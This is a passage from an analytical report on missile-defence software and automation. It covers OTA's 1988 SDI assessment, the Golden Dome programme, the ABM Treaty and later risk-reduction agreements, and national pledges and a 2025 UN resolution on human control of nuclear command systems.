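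The panel also suggested testing satellites already in orbit by feeding them simulated data. In November 1979, a test of this kind put a false attack on NORAD's live screens. If test data had leaked into an automated defence in the same way, the defence could have launched its interceptors.

### What OTA concluded in 1988

Congress had asked OTA whether SDI was technically possible and whether it could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. In assessing the software, OTA judged that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It meant a probability large enough to take seriously, but gave no figure. It arbitrarily defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance.

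Its reasoning was close to Parnas's. The long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification, which a missile defence would not get in battle. No existing system had to run without people while an enemy was trying to destroy it. The United States had experience only with defences that fired at warheads near the end of their flight, and it had never used those in battle.

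SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable, and that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence without complete testing. They had a fair point about how armed forces buy weapons, but the Aegis example is less reassuring about the weapons themselves. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, while its software was working as designed.

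OTA thought the defence might deter an attack even if its software was in doubt, because a Soviet planner couldn't be sure that it would fail. Deterrence of this kind works only if both sides are equally uncertain. If the Soviets had secretly found a way to tamper with the software, they would know that the defence would fail while American leaders were still relying on it.

OTA's measure of failure also covers only defences that fail to stop an attack, not those that fire when there is no attack. Making the software quicker to fire reduces the first risk but increases the second, the trade-off Schelling described for warning systems.

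### Shooting first in orbit

SDI's planners had assumed that American technology would stay ahead. OTA found that they had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable defences in orbit, a situation it warned "could place a high premium on striking first" at the other side's defences.

A weapon good enough to destroy missiles can usually destroy satellites too, and can do so earlier in its development, because satellites follow predictable orbits and are easier targets than a missile under power. So each side's space-based shield would threaten the other's. A country with no shield could still threaten one, for example with nuclear-armed rockets launched from the ground or space mines that travelled alongside the satellites. OTA thought the proposed American system would need "keep-out" zones around its satellites, which amounted to American control of parts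 of space.

In 2010 Forrest Morgan of RAND extended the argument to satellites in general. Satellites are hard to protect, and armed forces depend on them for communications, navigation and intelligence, so an enemy has a reason to attack them early in a conflict. This is the fast-attack case of the worked game, in which a government strikes on much weaker evidence that it is about to be attacked.

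On the Eastport panel's figures, at most about a tenth of the defending satellites could reach a large missile field at any moment, so an attacker firing from that field would have to disable only that tenth. The attacker would then have to launch at once, because low satellites cover 2,000 kilometres in about four and a half minutes and others would soon start to fill the gap. Armed satellites therefore add another source of false alarms, because a software fault that silenced a cluster of them above an enemy's missile fields would give the defender's leaders reason to expect a launch within minutes.

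A shield can also create danger before it is finished, because a rival that expects the completed shield to leave it helpless has a reason to act during deployment. OTA pointed out that the Soviet Union might try to prevent a full deployment by attacking the satellites while the United States was still putting them in place.

Satellites would probably need automated self-defence too. Two objects on crossing orbits can approach at 10 kilometres a second, so an intruder could cross a 100-kilometre keep-out zone in ten seconds. Two countries with such satellites in similar orbits would face the conditions Altmann and Sauer feared for drone swarms, with fast weapons close together and nobody able to intervene.

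Spreading the weapons over many satellites reduces the danger, because losing one matters less. The Eastport panel recommended this approach in 1985, and cheaper launches have since made it much more practical. The risk of debris may also restrain an attacker that relies on its own satellites, although jamming or dazzling a satellite creates no debris. But dispersal mainly helps against an attacker trying to destroy the whole constellation. An attacker who needs only a brief gap in coverage over one area has to defeat far fewer satellites.

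### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence against every kind of missile attack by major powers and smaller "rogue" states. It was to include interceptors in orbit, which the 1972 ABM Treaty had banned until the United States left it in 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would focus more narrowly on attacks by rogue states and on "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders.

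Guetlein said the Pentagon would connect its existing defences by 2028 and add new technology, such as directed-energy weapons and better sensors, by 2035. Interceptors in orbit are one of the most controversial parts of the plan. By August 2026, twelve companies had passed the first of four development milestones, with ground tests of propulsion and of passing data from sensors to interceptors. The next milestone requires them to fly an interceptor to a chosen place in space, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to order a full constellation.

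The first large tests of the wider Golden Dome system were meant to validate its software and the new links between sensors and weapons, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson explained in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in command and control (C2), according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

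*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes what battle management in orbit would have to automate. A large attack might involve hundreds of missiles, each within reach of several interceptors. Software would have to assign interceptors to missiles, leave some missiles for later defences, and reject apparent launches that were really decoys or debris. This would all happen within seconds, too fast for a person to decide on each shot.

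Guetlein is quoted as saying that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. This is close to what OTA expected in 1988, that the main human decision would be the move to alert. Raising the level of automation is a form of predelegation, because the person who does it approves later shots without seeing the targets.

It also conflicts with the programme's first priority. A surprise attack on the leadership would come while the system was still in its peacetime setting. An interceptor in orbit would have a few minutes at most to act, and somebody would first have to recognise the attack and change the setting. OTA wrote that a defence would need some way to go from peace to battle "in seconds" if no warning came. If software made that change, the promise of human control in peacetime would not cover the attack that the programme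 is mainly meant to stop. The problem is less severe for the programme's first stage, because existing interceptors on land and at sea mostly engage missiles later in flight, when there is more time.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think its least examined part is how it would become more automated as a threat accelerates. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns which signs trigger the change. They say the government has bought sensors and started buying interceptors, but its contracts don't yet include the rules that would connect the two or a test of those rules.

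Funding is the more immediate uncertainty. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fulfilling Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein put his programme at $185 billion over ten. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had refused to give the budget office the briefings it asked for, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the two figures describe the same system. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, then indicated that an extra $18 billion for 2027 was unlikely to pass.

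By mid-November, Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, was describing steady progress with money from the 2026 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026); a CR, or continuing resolution, is a stopgap budget. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reported a former defence official's doubts about the programme's future, given its cost, the partisan disputes and its association with Trump personally.

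### The case for stopping a small attack

SDI officials argued that even a partial defence would strengthen deterrence by making an attack's results unpredictable. The argument is stronger for a decapitation strike, because the attacker has to destroy nearly all its targets.

Suppose an enemy fires one missile at each of five command posts, and the defence stops half of all missiles. The attack has about a 3 per cent chance of destroying all five posts. That chance rises to 24 per cent with two missiles per post and 72 per cent with four. To have a good chance of destroying them all, the enemy has to launch a much larger attack, which is harder to disguise as an accident and more likely to bring full retaliation. A president who expected the command posts to survive would also have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Defending command posts in this way gives leaders time, as a survivable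 retaliatory force does.

Missile defence is most useful against a state with few missiles. To a larger nuclear power, the same defence can look like a way to stop whatever missiles it could still fire after an American first strike. Interceptors in orbit look even more threatening because they could also be used against satellites.

Russian officials have concentrated on that second use. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, said that Golden Dome included offensive capabilities despite its declared defensive purpose (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Gatilov Doubts the Defensive Character of "Golden Dome"*). In October Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry told the UN General Assembly that the programme would let the United States use force in space, from space and against objects there, the state news site Vesti.ru (2026) reported. Moscow has an obvious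 interest in describing an American defence this way, but OTA, working for the US Congress, had made the same technical point about weapons that could hit missiles.

American announcements also made the accusation easier to believe. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that on 14 September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, became the first American official to say plainly that the United States had "space control weapons" in orbit. The Hindustan Times' *China, Russia disapprove of US' space weapons* (2026) reports that both countries objected. Those weapons are separate from Golden Dome's interceptors, which have not yet flown, but a rival's planners have to consider both. Two months later the leaders of Russia, China and the United States declared they would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026).

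### Which objections still stand

Some of the 1980s objections are much weaker now. OTA expected computers to become fast enough, and they have. AI now writes large programs, and machine-checked proofs cover programs far longer than the 500 lines that verification researchers considered large in 1985. Companies operate constellations of thousands of satellites that steer largely automatically, though not under attack. Simulators can run a battle many more times, and with more varied attacks, than the Eastport panel could have hoped. These advances should remove many of the ordinary programming errors that were a large part of Parnas's concern.

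Parnas's objection about specifications still stands. AI can check that a program does what its designers asked and help them think of attacks they had missed, but it cannot show them what an enemy's secret decoys look like. A simulated battle contains only the behaviour that people or programs put into it. Modern machine learning does not depend on rules copied from experts, but it needs examples, and there are no recordings of a mass missile attack. Its decisions can also be as hard to predict as those of the programs he distrusted.

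Parnas also argued that nobody could correct the software during the battle. AI might now find a fault and rewrite the code within minutes, which no team of programmers could have done in 1985. That could help in the later phases of a missile's flight, but it is too slow for the boost phase. It would also give untested code control of weapons while an enemy was trying to confuse it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant's preferred remedy is to agree on rules in advance. They point to Israel's civil-defence command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it. Israel wrote those rules beforehand and has practised them against thousands of real launches. An interceptor in orbit would have no such record before its first war. It could also mistakenly destroy another country's rocket during a crisis, a more serious error than a false siren that sends people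 to shelters for a few minutes.

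## How did past agreements limit defences and slow down crises?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between Washington and Moscow, in force from 1972 to 2002, limited each side to a few defended sites and banned interceptors in orbit, which the United States now plans to deploy under Golden Dome. Each side could check on the other because a nationwide defence needed huge radars, which satellites could photograph years before they were ready. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew after giving notice. Agreements on how forces behave near each other, which did not limit weapons, have lasted longer. In 1994 the two countries pledged to stop aiming missiles at each other, but neither could check that the other had done so, and either could reverse the change within minutes.

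### Why a shield can make a crisis worse

Suppose one country has 1,500 nuclear warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 200. If the country launches them all, 1,300 get through and destroy the rival. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 85 per cent of the warheads before they can be launched, only 225 are left for retaliation, and the shield stops all but 25. The shield stops 13 per cent of a full attack but 89 per cent of a retaliation, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first.

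Twenty-five warheads could still destroy 25 cities, so no sane leader would strike first in peacetime. But a leader who thought war was coming anyway would be choosing between facing 25 warheads and facing 1,300. In the worked game on striking first, the shield lowers the threshold for a first strike much as a fast attack does. The side with 1,500 warheads can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to launch on warning.

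A given shield also matters more as arsenals shrink. The table assumes that each interceptor stops one warhead.

| Warheads before the attack | Left after losing 85% | Get past 100 interceptors | Get past 200 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 450 | 350 | 250 |
| 1,500 | 225 | 125 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 0 |

The side facing the shield has several ways to restore its ability to retaliate. To get 225 warheads past 200 interceptors, it needs 425 to survive. If it still expects to lose 85 per cent of its warheads, it must build up to about 2,830, or nearly seven new ones for each interceptor. It could instead protect its forces better, so that 28 per cent survive instead of 15, or build weapons that interceptors cannot hit.

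The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* (2010) explains that defences can add to stability if they protect a country's retaliatory missiles. Defences that a retaliatory strike could easily penetrate do little harm. Defences are dangerous when they protect a country's territory, population or leadership well enough to blunt a retaliatory strike.

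### What the ABM Treaty banned

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying a defence of their whole territory or "a base for such a defense". Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose its silos in North Dakota, then shut the site in 1976 because the small protection it gave wasn't worth the cost.

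The exceptions fit the theory well, because a country that wants to be able to wait out an attack needs to protect its leaders and silos. They also fit what each side was already building. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty to President Richard Nixon, said the only defence the United States had to give up was a second site for defending silos, which it had started building in Montana.

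Other articles kept the two sides from getting around the limits. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither could give air-defence missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. Launchers could fire only one interceptor at a time, and the treaty banned "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for reloading them quickly. Without these rules, a site with 100 launchers might have fired several hundred interceptors in one battle. The reloading ban was the closest the treaty came to limiting automation. None of its articles mentions computers or the software that tracks warheads and assigns interceptors to them.

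### Why satellites could check it

Under the treaty, each side checked the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", mostly satellites, without inspections. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide things from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met in private to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

Satellites were enough to verify compliance because the treaty concentrated on the part of a defence that took longest to build. A factory could make interceptors in secret, but in 1972 the radars that guided them needed enormous buildings and years of construction. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which the negotiators attached to the treaty, limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets. A radar's average power in watts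 multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million, so one with a 300-square-metre antenna could emit at most 10,000 watts on average. The limit did not apply to radars at permitted defence sites and test ranges, or to those used for early warning, tracking objects in space or verifying treaties.

Early-warning radars were hard to regulate because both sides needed powerful ones, which could also have helped to run a missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can see approaching warheads but is poorly suited to running a defence, because it loses them as they fly on towards inland targets and is easy to attack. Whether a radar was legal depended on its location and the direction it faced, both of which satellites could see.

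These rules gave each side a long breakout time, the time a party needs to go from complying with an agreement to gaining a military benefit by breaking it. Suppose a country could secretly build 50 interceptors a month but needed five years to build its radars. Its rival would probably notice the radars in the first year or two and have at least three years to respond. If the radars were already in place, the country could have 200 interceptors ready in four months. Mobile and orbiting defences also threatened to shorten breakout time, because they could leave the factory nearly ready to use.

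### The 1985 reinterpretation

The treaty was much less clear about technologies that did not exist yet. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced a new reading of it on television. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this "broad" interpretation would have let the United States develop and test, but not deploy, space-based defences that used lasers or particle beams.

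The argument depended on two passages. The treaty defines a defence as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under Agreed Statement D, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", the two sides would discuss specific limits on them and amend the treaty.

On the broad reading, the treaty's definition covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, so the ban on space-based systems did not apply to lasers. The only rule for lasers was Statement D, which concerned deployment. Since Statement D provided for the possibility that such systems would be created, developing and testing them had to be legal on this reading.

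On the traditional, "narrow" reading, the word "currently" shows that the three components were examples. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", the term used in the ban on space-based defences. The statement's opening words tie it to the article on permitted land sites, where testing was legal anyway, so it did not need to create an exception for space.

The narrow reading fits the text better. In its 1972 explanation, the State Department also said that the treaty defined a defence by its function, and described the ban on developing and testing space-based systems without any exception for new technology. The explanation favours the broad reading on one point, because its passage on future systems mentions only deployment. All but one of the senior American negotiators rejected the broad reading. Its supporters made a practical case as well as a legal one. The Heritage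 Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the narrow reading stopped scientists from testing the new devices realistically, and so from finding out whether they would work.

Five days after McFarlane's announcement, Reagan signed *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a White House directive that called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one. Reagan accepted that this would take more time and money. In 1987 Congress barred tests beyond the narrow reading, and the Soviet Union refused for years to sign a treaty cutting offensive weapons unless Washington accepted that limit. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading on 13 July 1993, according to a chronology from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), and applied the ban to all technologies. Golden Dome's planned interceptors would have been illegal even on the broad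 reading, because they are rockets, not lasers.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars anywhere. Satellite photographs could not show what the radar was for, but the building closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars and would have filled a gap in their coverage.

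The dispute lasted six years. In 1987 Moscow let a team from the US Congress inspect the site, then stopped construction. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* shows that American delegates to the treaty's third review still had instructions to get the radar dismantled. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

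The visitors had found ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, and the radar's frequency was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. The Soviet military had probably put it there to save money, since covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia. The treaty's placement rule therefore made good warning more expensive, and good warning also matters in a crisis.

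Verification worked well in this episode, because the United States found the radar years before it could operate, and the radar never became operational. Getting it removed was much harder. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss a complaint but not rule on it, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar only after its own politics had changed.

### The American withdrawal

Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk. American negotiators said in 1972 that failing to agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could count as such an event. The two governments signed the next treaty on offensive weapons seven years later, and it never came into force, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until the 2000s.

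On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect the following June, as the White House's *Statement by the President* (2002) confirmed. In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said, without accusing Russia of anything, that it had to defend its territory, its forces abroad and its friends because other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles.

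President Vladimir Putin replied the same day in a statement that Lavrov (2001) passed to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001*. Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long had ways of getting past missile defences. In 1991 the Soviet Union had warned that it would leave START, the treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia did not carry out the threat.

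James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) that the United States did not need to leave the treaty. It would have allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, while the United States had deployed only 44 in Alaska and California, mainly against North Korea. But the treaty also banned any defence of the whole national territory, however small. A North Dakota site meant to protect every state would have started another legal dispute, and the Bush administration also wanted to develop mobile and sea-based defences.

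### Did the withdrawal cause an arms race?

Acton says the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty fuelled arms races with both Russia and China. In March 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* reports that Putin described Russia's new weapons as the answer to the withdrawal. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from January 2026 reports that Putin warned in 2001 that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that did not fly like ballistic missiles, and that he said tests of the cruise missile and the torpedo had succeeded in late October 2025.

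Costlow (2021) disputes that the end of the treaty set off an arms race, at least in the number of weapons. In a race, Russia should have built more missiles to overwhelm the American defence. Instead, its totals for missiles, launchers and warheads fell substantially after 2000, when it had an estimated 756 land-based and 348 submarine-launched missiles.

The falling numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Russia was retiring old Soviet missiles that it could not afford to replace and might have cut further if the treaty had survived. Calculations about missile shields also suggest that building more warheads is the most expensive response. Gliders and torpedoes are other ways to get past interceptors, and a count of missiles does not measure them.

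Acton's evidence on timing also has a weakness. Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, only two years after the treaty ended, so its designers must have started work while the treaty was still in force. Soviet engineers had worked on gliders since the 1980s, when they were worried about SDI. That supports the view that missile defences provoke new weapons, but it does not show that leaving the treaty did. An article in War on the Rocks describes the new Russian weapons as a hedge, costing billions, against American defences that do not exist yet. Russia will deploy them in small numbers, and they do not change the nuclear balance.

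China had more reason to worry than Russia. Forty-four perfect interceptors would hardly affect a Russian retaliation of 225 warheads. In 2001 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, so after losing 85 per cent of them it would have had three left. Acton notes that China has since put several warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 tested a glider launched from orbit. An American general responsible for defending North America said China wanted the weapons that survived an American first strike to get through American defences. The treaty never limited China, which also had other reasons to build up, including its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan, and nobody can say how much smaller its arsenal would be if the treaty had lasted.

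### Rules for messages, ships and missile tests

Other agreements tried to keep accidents and misunderstandings from escalating, without limiting arms. They used what diplomats call confidence-building measures, such as notification, dialogue or an incident procedure, to lower the risk that one side would misread the other.

The first of these agreements set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, messages between the American and Soviet leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones, so each side got a written text that it could translate and think about. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without the message, Soviet officers might have wondered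 where the aircraft were going.

In the accidents agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised launches. Each also promised to tell the other at once if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement covered false alarms but left each government to judge which ones were serious enough to report. After the American press reported the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a complaint.

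The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 has the best record. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft flew threateningly close. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main rules required ships to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic, and ships that were spying had to keep a safe distance. The agreement also banned mock attacks. Officers from the two navies have met regularly to go over complaints.

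Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the speed of the talks to the naval staffs who held them. They settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO countries eventually signed such agreements with Moscow. The U.S.–Soviet agreement survived the worst tensions of the 1980s and the end of the Soviet Union. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), a historian recalled American and Russian delegations toasting it on its fortieth anniversary. No celebration was expected for the fiftieth because Russia was at war in Ukraine.

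Such rules mostly work when neither side wants a collision. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed and where the 1972 rules for the high seas did not settle the dispute. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea and the drone crashed, but neither incident led to shooting.

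Two later agreements dealt with other sources of alarm. In 1988 the two countries agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests, and to give the launch area and expected place of impact. Such notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators. The United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990) is the published text of an agreement that Admiral Crowe signed in Moscow in 1989, a year after Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down. It covers accidental border crossings, the dangerous use of lasers, and interference with the other side's command and control networks that could injure people or damage equipment. The rule on network interference was unusual for its time, because an officer cannot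 see such interference as easily as a ship on a collision course.

### Missiles aimed at the sea

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that their countries would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other by the end of May. The United States set its land-based missiles to target the open ocean, so one launched by accident would probably have fallen into the sea instead of on a Russian city.

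The pledge to change missile targets could not reassure either government in a crisis. Target coordinates are stored in computer memory, where satellites cannot see them. Launch crews could also restore the old targets in minutes at most, which is less time than a missile takes to arrive. A government that feared an attack would therefore have to assume that the other side had already restored them.

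The joint warning centre was more ambitious. Over the new year of 2000, Russian officers joined American ones in Colorado to watch for false warnings caused by the millennium computer bug. On 4 June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum, listed in the National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense* (2021), to set up a permanent centre for sharing early-warning data and launch notices. The centre never opened. By most accounts, arguments over taxes and legal liability delayed it until neither government cared enough to finish it.

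The centre might have cleared up an alarm like the one in 1995 within minutes, because Russian officers working alongside American ones would have seen American satellite data on the same rocket. It would have been less useful if Russia had suspected the United States itself of attacking. An attacker would also deny a launch, so the Russian officers could not have relied on American reassurance and would have needed raw data that the Americans could not easily fake.

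### What lasted and why

The agreements limited hardware, conduct or settings, and how well each worked depended mostly on what the other side could see and what a government gave up by complying.

| What the agreement covered | Examples | How the other side could check | Time needed to reverse it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | ABM Treaty, New START | Satellites; inspections under New START | Months to years | Held for years, then ended by political decision |
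| Conduct | Incidents at Sea, launch notices | Crews and radars saw breaches directly | None | Mostly lasted, with occasional breaches |
| Settings | De-targeting | It could not | Minutes at most | Nobody knows whether it held |

Unlike the other agreements, limits on hardware directly changed how much a side could gain by striking first. They were also harder to sustain, because governments give up military options under such treaties and leave when they want those options back. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden one.

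States gave up much less under conduct rules. A navy that promises not to ram ships loses nothing it needs in a war, and a captain knows at once if the other side breaks the rule. A single breach gives neither side a decisive advantage, so the wronged side can complain at the next meeting and carry on. But these rules do not change the incentives that make a severe crisis dangerous.

De-targeting was an even smaller concession, since either side could reverse it at any time. It reassured each side only as far as that side trusted the other's promise, and such trust is lowest in a crisis. The treaties on long-range weapons never tried to limit alert settings or the rules inside warning software.

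New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) calls the expiry the logical end of a process that included Russia's suspension of the treaty's verification in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's preamble acknowledged a link between offence and defence that would grow more important as the number of warheads fell. Russia said in 2010 that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces, while the United States said that the preamble did not limit its defences.

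No treaty now limits the number of US interceptors or Russian warheads. The United States can add interceptors, in orbit or on the ground, and Russia can respond fairly quickly by putting more warheads on the missiles it already has.

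## What have states promised about human control?

The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, which a government can drop without notice, whereas withdrawing from the ABM Treaty required six months' notice. They also mainly cover the launch decision. No international agreement requires a person to approve what software does when it shoots down missiles, answers a cyberattack or returns conventional fire.

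### The launch decision

The best-known American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The United States committed to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The same year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a joint paper, but replaced "in the loop" with "human control and involvement". That wording is looser, since an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved in whatever the software does.

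The word "informing" matters most for missile warning. Warning data inform the president's decision, so on a natural reading the promise covers the warning centres as well as the launch order. Launch detection is critical but already automatic, so the three governments presumably mean that people must review the data before a president acts on them. Because the pledge does not define "critical" or "involvement", it is hard to tell how much review would satisfy it.

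Congress has also put part of the idea into law. Its defence authorisation act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy does not cover the warning data that lead up to a decision.

China's commitment is narrower. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint text, and each government reported the statement in its own account of the meeting. Scharre and Depp had argued for such a commitment, and in 2026 they called it a valuable first step.

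The United States has repeated its promise under a new president. In October 2025 France spoke at the UN for itself, Britain and the Trump administration, and its *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeats the three countries' 2022 wording, including the word "informing". The understanding with China has had less visible follow-up, apart from the planned talks with China and Russia on nuclear risks.

Russia has not joined these promises. In a June position paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) supported keeping human control, but wrote that each state should decide what form that control takes and that it need not be direct. Its list of acceptable methods includes making a system more reliable, limiting its targets, operating time and area, and being able to step in and switch it off. This definition is broad enough that it could cover even the fully automatic version of Perimeter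 that Soviet planners rejected, since a leader would have switched it on and could have cancelled it.

The paper is also inconsistent. It objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the international debate because it considers them subjective, yet it puts greater reliability first among its own methods of human control.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states that have not done so to publish policies affirming this, and affirming that such systems will not "autonomously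 initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also calls for confidence-building measures and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. The resolution is not legally binding.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

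| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature without agreed definitions; nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion, as part of wider talks on strategic stability |
| Israel | Against | None in its statements on that year's nuclear resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | Not clear |
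| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | NC3 is complex and needs more discussion; AI might improve it; states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |

The Chinese and Pakistani reasons come from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. India's reasons come from a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), where the Indian delegate also said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

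The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it might reduce false alarms. Japan abstained because it wanted a more balanced text, and Australia wanted the same but voted in favor. The objection does not explain why the three governments voted against a demand so close to their own promise, since India raised a similar concern and only abstained. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The wording may also have mattered, because the Assembly asked for human control over whole NC3 systems, while the three governments had promised it only for critical actions.

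Russia's complaint about definitions is stronger than its record might suggest. Its delegate argued, according to a United Nations transcript, that without a shared meaning for "artificial intelligence" or "human control", any commitment could be interpreted in different ways. Switzerland voted for the resolution but similarly criticized it for not addressing what human control requires in the nuclear field. A demand that every government can already claim to meet will not change much. But states could have used the discussions the resolution calls for to settle those meanings, and Russia opposed the discussions too.

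### The Pentagon's rules for weapons

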